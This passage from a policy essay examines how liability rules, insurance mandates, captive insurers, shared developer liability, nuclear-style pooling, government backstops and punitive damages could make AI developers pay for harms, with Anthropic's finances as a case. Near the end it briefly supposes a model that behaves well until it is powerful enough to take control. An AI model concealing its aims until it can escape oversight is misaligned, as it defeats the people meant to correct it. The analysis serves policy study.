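The $750,000 trucking minimum has not changed in over forty years. FMCSA calculates that it would have been about $2.2 million in 2024 if it had kept up with general prices, and $3.7 million if it had kept up with medical costs. A May 2026 amendment from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) gives an adjusted figure of $5.8 million, measured from 1980, when Congress set the amount. A House bill would raise the minimum to $5 million (Lockridge, 2026, *Bill in House Would Raise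 Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers*).

The amendment also quotes a recommendation that the minimum be high enough to make insurers inspect trucking companies on site, and that the government update it regularly. This is a practical application of Shavell's argument. An insurer with $750,000 at risk has less reason to inspect a company than one with $5 million at risk, so when inflation erodes the minimum, it weakens prevention as well as compensation.

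The federal government left its oil and gas bond amounts, set in the 1950s and 1960, unchanged for even longer, until June 2024. State bonds have often been too small as well. *Managing Environmental Liability* compares required bonds with what 13 states spent on plugging abandoned wells, and finds that in 11 of them the bonds did not cover the average cost.

This could affect S within a few years. Suppose the law required $6 million of capital and cover in total, slightly more than the threshold. The test would save S $54,000. If the price of the test rose 3 percent a year, it would cost more than that within three years, and S would stop testing. The law should raise the required amount automatically every year, using an index of the costs victims face, so that the legislature doesn't have to act again.

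### The AI insurance market in 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI. Trout thinks these policies probably cover most small AI accidents, because courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer. Insurers call this "silent AI" and dislike it because they may be covering a risk they never priced. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market split on whether these policies cover AI, and silent wording could lead to disputes over several kinds of policy.

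Insurers are now excluding AI risk from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that they appeared to be preparing to do so. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and most of the affected businesses hadn't checked their coverage.

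In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean. Suppose S's agent ignored a temperature warning, but the fire started because a worker had fitted the wrong valve. The insurer would argue that the fire arose out of AI and so was excluded, while S would argue that it arose out of the valve. The stranger could wait years for the dispute to be resolved.

Some new companies sell insurance for AI. Testudo covers companies whose generative AI causes harm, according to S&P Global. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October. Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would be very close to what Shavell means by an insurer that can observe care, and it could also stop accidents directly.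 But the stranger's loss alone is $10 million, so Harbor will need backing from larger insurers to cover many companies like S.

This kind of monitoring is still unusual. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* finds only initial signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, and people in the industry expect standard methods to take time to develop. A law that required $10 million of cover now might therefore produce the result in the fourth row of the table, where the stranger is paid but S has no reason to test.

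The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower (cited by Reuters in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, Insurance Journal, 2025). Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. A senior executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers lacked the capacity to cover companies that provide models. For comparison, EconoFact notes that Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds toward a $1.5 billion settlement.

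### Captive insurers as a substitute

The same report said OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money in a captive insurer. Whether a captive helps victims depends on the money in it. A fully funded captive is in effect a capital requirement. If P put $10 million in cash into a captive and could not take it back, the stranger would be fully paid. P would also have good reason to test, because it would be losing its own money, and no outside insurer would have to monitor P.

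A captive insurer, one owned by a company it insures, can pay victims little if it has little money. Its managers may also not press its owner about testing the way an outside insurer would, because they work for the owner too. Trout would not let a captive that insures only its owner satisfy an insurance mandate. A less strict rule could count a captive's coverage only up to the cash it holds for victims, plus any insurance it has bought from outside insurers.

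### When many companies run the same model

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies like S, all of which test. Each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a $10 million loss, so the insurer expects one loss a year and collects $10 million in premiums. With $40 million on hand, it could pay every claim in all but about four years out of a thousand.

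Now suppose all thousand companies run the same model, and the danger is a single flaw that would make every copy fail at once. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but it comes as one $10 billion loss about every thousand years. The insurer would look very profitable until then, but would then pay each victim less than half a cent per dollar of loss. Fasken's *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025) lists such simultaneous failures among insurers' main worries and says their usual risk models are not built for them.

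Real risks mix the two. A bad setting at S affects only S, while a flaw that P introduced in training affects every business that uses the model. An insurer can limit how many of its clients use any one model, but this helps less if nearly every business runs a model from one of a few developers. It can also cap its total payments for a single flaw, which protects the insurer but leaves victims to share the capped amount. A regulator should therefore ask which models an insurer's clients use, and how much the insurer could pay if the most popular one failed. The problem would be worst for P's own captive insurer, because it would cover only P's model.

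An industry can deal with losses too large for a single insurer by sharing them through a pool, as the nuclear power industry does.

### Laws and proposals that require AI insurance

Some laws already require insurance for particular uses of AI. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own assets. That is far more than the state requires of ordinary drivers, and it would almost be enough to make S test.

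The European Parliament listed compulsory insurance for robots among its options in 2017, and in 2020 it proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable and insure against that liability. The proposal capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Under those caps, the stranger would have collected about a tenth of her loss, and S would still have skipped the test because it had so little at stake. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022.

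Trout proposes a mandate that would require a few leading developers to insure only against catastrophes and would encourage them to form a specialized insurer, possibly one they own together. Trout thinks a broad mandate covering routine accidents would do less good, because market pressure already makes companies careful about those. That seems right for harm to customers, but it is less convincing for a company like S, which could burn down a stranger's warehouse without losing customers. Trout does expect insurers to be able to correct the incentives of smaller AI companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. S is much smaller than the developers Trout has in mind, but it has the same problem, and insurers in other industries routinely cover losses as large as the $10 million S could cause.

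## When the harm exceeds what any AI developer can pay

A capital or insurance rule can make S able to pay for a $10 million fire, but not for a loss larger than everything the developer and its insurers have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful case for estimating that limit because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### What Anthropic could pay

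At the end of June, only two non-bank companies held more cash than Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Its cash and short-term investments totaled $122 billion according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), or $131 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, because the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) lists them as sellers too. A generous round estimate of the company's funds is $200 billion.

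Insurance adds little to what a developer can pay. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

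Anthropic could easily pay for a $1 billion loss. It could also pay for a $100 billion loss if it stayed in business, but not if the disaster closed it. The company has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and by Tully's account it can't cancel 70 percent of them, or $441 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts and would generally rank equally with the victims. Claims would then total $541 billion, with $200 billion available to pay them, and the victims would get about 37 cents on the dollar.

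That is a rough estimate. The suppliers would have to look for other customers, which would reduce their claims, although few people might want computing power just after an AI disaster. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised some of its own customers unlimited reimbursement, so they could add claims too.

Losses could also be much larger than $100 billion. Friedman compares them to Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, eighty times what Anthropic has.

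### Why market value is a poor guide

Anthropic's IPO price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. A company with that valuation may still be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss, because investors paid that price for only about 5 percent of the company, and the shares belong to the shareholders, whom the victims can't force to pay.

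Most of the $1.5 trillion also reflects expected future profits, and a disaster would change those expectations. If $200 billion of the value were cash and the disaster cut the value of the remaining $1.3 trillion business by 80 percent, the business would be worth $260 billion. Victims who took over the whole company in bankruptcy would then have $460 billion to cover their $1 trillion in losses.

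Anthropic couldn't cover the shortfall by selling new shares, because nobody would buy them. If someone invested another $50 billion, the company would have $510 billion and still owe $1 trillion, so all the new money would go to the victims.

| Loss | Victims collect if the business survives | Victims collect if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Closure is unlikely |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | About $37 billion |
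| $1 trillion | About $460 billion | About $139 billion |

A company's market value is a better guide than its bank balance to how careful it will be, because shareholders could lose all of that value. Anthropic's shareholders have $1.5 trillion at stake, which gives the company more reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than its cash alone would. But that reason stops growing once the harm is large enough to make the shares worthless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, makes this point with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the loss would be $10 trillion, far more than the shares are worth. The shareholders would therefore lose no more if the system killed ten million people.

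### Making shareholders pay in proportion

If Anthropic paid $200 billion of a $1 trillion loss, its shareholders would owe the other $800 billion under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule. Each would owe in proportion to their stake, about 53 cents for every dollar of stock at the November price. Someone who had bought $10,000 of shares at that price would lose them and owe about $5,300 more.

Shareholders would want to sell as soon as they heard of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that came first.

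The rule could also prevent harm, because investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous company. If the chance of the $1 trillion loss were 1 in 1,000 a year, shareholders would expect to owe an average of $800 million a year. Managers could raise the share price by reducing that risk.

The main objection, which Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest made in 1992, is that the shares would move to investors from whom American courts can't collect. A rich investor could also buy shares through a shell company that owned nothing else, much as P uses S. The law could treat whoever supplied the money as the shareholder, which would deal with most domestic shells but not with foreign investors who keep their wealth abroad. Even so, if courts couldn't collect from the holders of a third of the shares, the other shareholders would still owe $533 billion.

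Anthropic's structure raises another difficulty for a rule that assigns liability by financial stake. One special share gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust can choose a majority of the directors. Neither the special share nor the trust's stock carries any right to profits, so liability would fall largely on investors who can't replace the managers and can only sell their shares. The rule would also have to assign some liability to those who have control.

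It would also fail to cover the losses from a bad enough disaster. After a $16 trillion loss, the investor with $10,000 of shares would owe about $105,000, and many people in that position would go bankrupt. A founder might owe billions and own little besides the same worthless stock.

### Making rival developers pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability among developers. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading developers would owe the rest, divided according to how risky each was. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims when another insurer fails.

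Suppose developer A has $50 billion and causes $150 billion of harm. Under Friedman's proposal, the other developers would owe the remaining $100 billion, and developer B, with a 40 percent share, would owe $40 billion. Say B has a tool that would cut A's yearly chance of such a disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, and that supplying it would cost B $20 million a year. Under existing law, B would gain nothing from helping A. Under the proposal, B's expected bill would fall by $40 million a year, so B would share the tool.

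Friedman would make rivals pay only after A has run out of money, because A might take more risks if they shared its losses sooner. A would still lose its whole $50 billion, so it would have as much reason to be careful as it does now. Friedman adds that the public already bears the cost of A's excess risk, and that rivals are better placed to reduce it. Friedman also considers collecting from rivals before A fails, perhaps as loans that A must repay, in case bankruptcy would force A to abandon valuable safety work or sell its technology to someone more reckless.

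The answer on moral hazard is convincing, but the formula for dividing the bill is less so. Friedman suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size, and revenue, and *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* compares this to how the government charges banks for deposit insurance. These mostly measure a developer's size. If B spent $1 billion a year on testing, its share would stay at 40 percent unless the formula also counted testing. The law would also need to cover whole corporate groups, or P could put its model in a subsidiary and make the subsidiary the member instead.

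Guaranty associations also work on a much smaller scale. They usually limit what they pay on each claim, often to $300,000 or $500,000, and how much they can charge members in a year. They can expect most insurers to be healthy when one fails, but an AI disaster could scare away every developer's customers at once. Five developers with $200 billion each would have to hand over everything to cover a $1 trillion loss, and they could cover only about 6% of a $16 trillion loss.

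### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

American reactor operators must already help pay for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has extended to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened.

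With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total for one accident at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge that operators may also owe. The industry is not liable beyond that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more.

A $10 billion accident would cost the insurers $500 million and the operators $100 million per reactor. The operators' share could take years to arrive, because the law limits their payments to about $25 million per reactor per year. A $100 billion accident would leave about $84 billion in uncovered damage for Congress to consider.

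The scheme has paid victims quickly at least once. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer, which was then $140 million. No accident has ever required the operators to pay into the second layer, so nobody knows how well that layer would work.

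Several features would suit AI. Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, so they don't have to set aside $15 billion in advance. The insurance also covers suppliers and others who may be liable, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake. An AI version could pay someone like the stranger whether P or S was at fault. Congress also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021 on how much private insurance was available and whether operators could afford larger payments. AI developers' finances change much faster, so an AI law would need such reviews more often.

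The small number of AI developers is a problem, though. Raising $100 billion would take about $1.05 billion each from 95 reactors, but $20 billion each from five developers. Reactors are also easy to find, because the government licenses and inspects every one. AI models can be copied onto rented computers, and a developer in another country, or someone running a downloaded model, could cause a disaster without ever having joined the scheme.

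Copying the nuclear liability cap would make matters worse. Suppose a developer with $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss that it would survive. Without a cap, it expects to pay $100 million a year. With a $16.3 billion cap, the whole industry would expect to pay only $16.3 million. Congress accepted the cap to encourage private investment in nuclear power. AI developers don't seem to need that encouragement, since Anthropic raised a record sum without a cap.

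### The government as insurer of last resort

A government would probably help the victims of an AI catastrophe even if no law required it. This help amounts to free insurance for developers unless the government charges them for it in advance.

The American terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002, shows how a formal backstop can work. An insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a national limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The government can recover some of its money later through surcharges on policies, but it charges insurers nothing beforehand. The lack of an upfront charge matters more for AI than for terrorism, because a developer has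 far more influence over whether its model is safe than an office building's owner has over whether terrorists attack.

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government agree to pay for catastrophes too large to insure and charge each developer a yearly fee based on its risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The fair fee is $1 billion. If the developer could halve the risk for $300 million, it would save $500 million in fees. The fee would give the developer this incentive however little it could pay after a disaster, as long as it had to pay the fee before running the model.

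The fee is hard to set because nobody knows the odds of a disaster. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the fair fee is $100 billion, which no developer could afford. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward honest answers without waiting for a disaster to show who was right. The estimates would still be rough, but charging nothing amounts to estimating the risk at zero. A harder problem is political pressure to keep fees low. The federal flood insurance programme has often charged too little to cover its risks, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt.

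### Charging for catastrophes in smaller cases

Courts could impose something like Trout's fee without a new agency. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's actual loss, in smaller cases related to those disasters. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim, which is to make developers expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause.

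Suppose there is the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and the developer and its shareholders together have $1 trillion to lose. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but their expected loss is only $100 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model also causes five small accidents a year, each costing $10 million. To make up the $900 million difference, a court would have to add $180 million to the damages for each small accident.

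If a $300 million fix would halve both kinds of risk, it would prevent $525 million of expected harm. With ordinary damages, the fix would save the developer only $75 million in expected liability, so the developer would skip it. With punitive damages, the fix would save the full $525 million, so the developer would have reason to make it.

A reader of Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* objected that developers might suppress the small accidents. Suppose a $100 million filter would stop all five accidents but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. The developer would save $950 million by installing it, and would then have almost no reason to buy the fix. Everyone else would also lose the accidents as a warning of the weakness.

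Weil agrees that this is a danger, and replies that the extra damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. If preventing a type of accident does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, courts should award little or no extra damages for it, and the filter would then save the developer only $50 million. This fixes the incentive in theory, but a court would have to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Weil asks AI safety researchers to start developing methods for this.

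Existing law is another obstacle. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss. The example requires eighteen times the loss. A legislature could relax the first rule much more easily than the constitutional limit.

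Punitive damages also work only if the defendant can pay them. Each small accident would now cost $190 million, so P could pay for two and S couldn't pay for any. Weil would address this partly by requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil at Harvard College (2026).

### Losses that nobody survives to claim

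Weil's method depends on small accidents that warn of the large one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability does not deal well with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to be preceded by such warnings. For example, if a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, courts would have no earlier cases in which to award the extra damages.

Human extinction is the extreme case. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent. Nobody would be left to sue, so the developer's expected payment for that outcome is zero whether it has $200,000 or $200 billion. Requiring its shareholders, its rivals or the government to pay as well wouldn't change that.

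The people who run a developer would die too, which gives them a non-financial reason to be careful. But they may think the danger is small, or that someone else will take the risk if they don't. Elon Musk has said he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded they would arrive with or without him.

A safeguard against such losses therefore has to take effect before the harm. A fee like Trout's would, as would rules that require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft and show that they can shut it down. Shavell has argued since 1984 that regulation has an advantage over liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, and extinction is the most extreme case of such harm. Rules for everyone would also make it easier for each developer to be cautious. Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model for more testing could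 hurt its competitive position, and a delay would hurt it less if its rivals had to run the same tests.

Regulation has its own weaknesses. Friedman points out that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, and that a rule covering only models above a certain size would miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil prefers liability because it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create. That is a good argument for losses a developer can pay for, and for larger losses preceded by warning incidents that lead to lawsuits. The argument doesn't cover a sudden disaster with no survivors, where the case for regulation is strongest.

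Such rules also need a penalty other than a fine, because a fine would do little to deter S. If a regulator could stop a model from running until the model had passed its tests, the rule would work against S as well as against Anthropic, at least while the model stayed on computers the regulator could reach.
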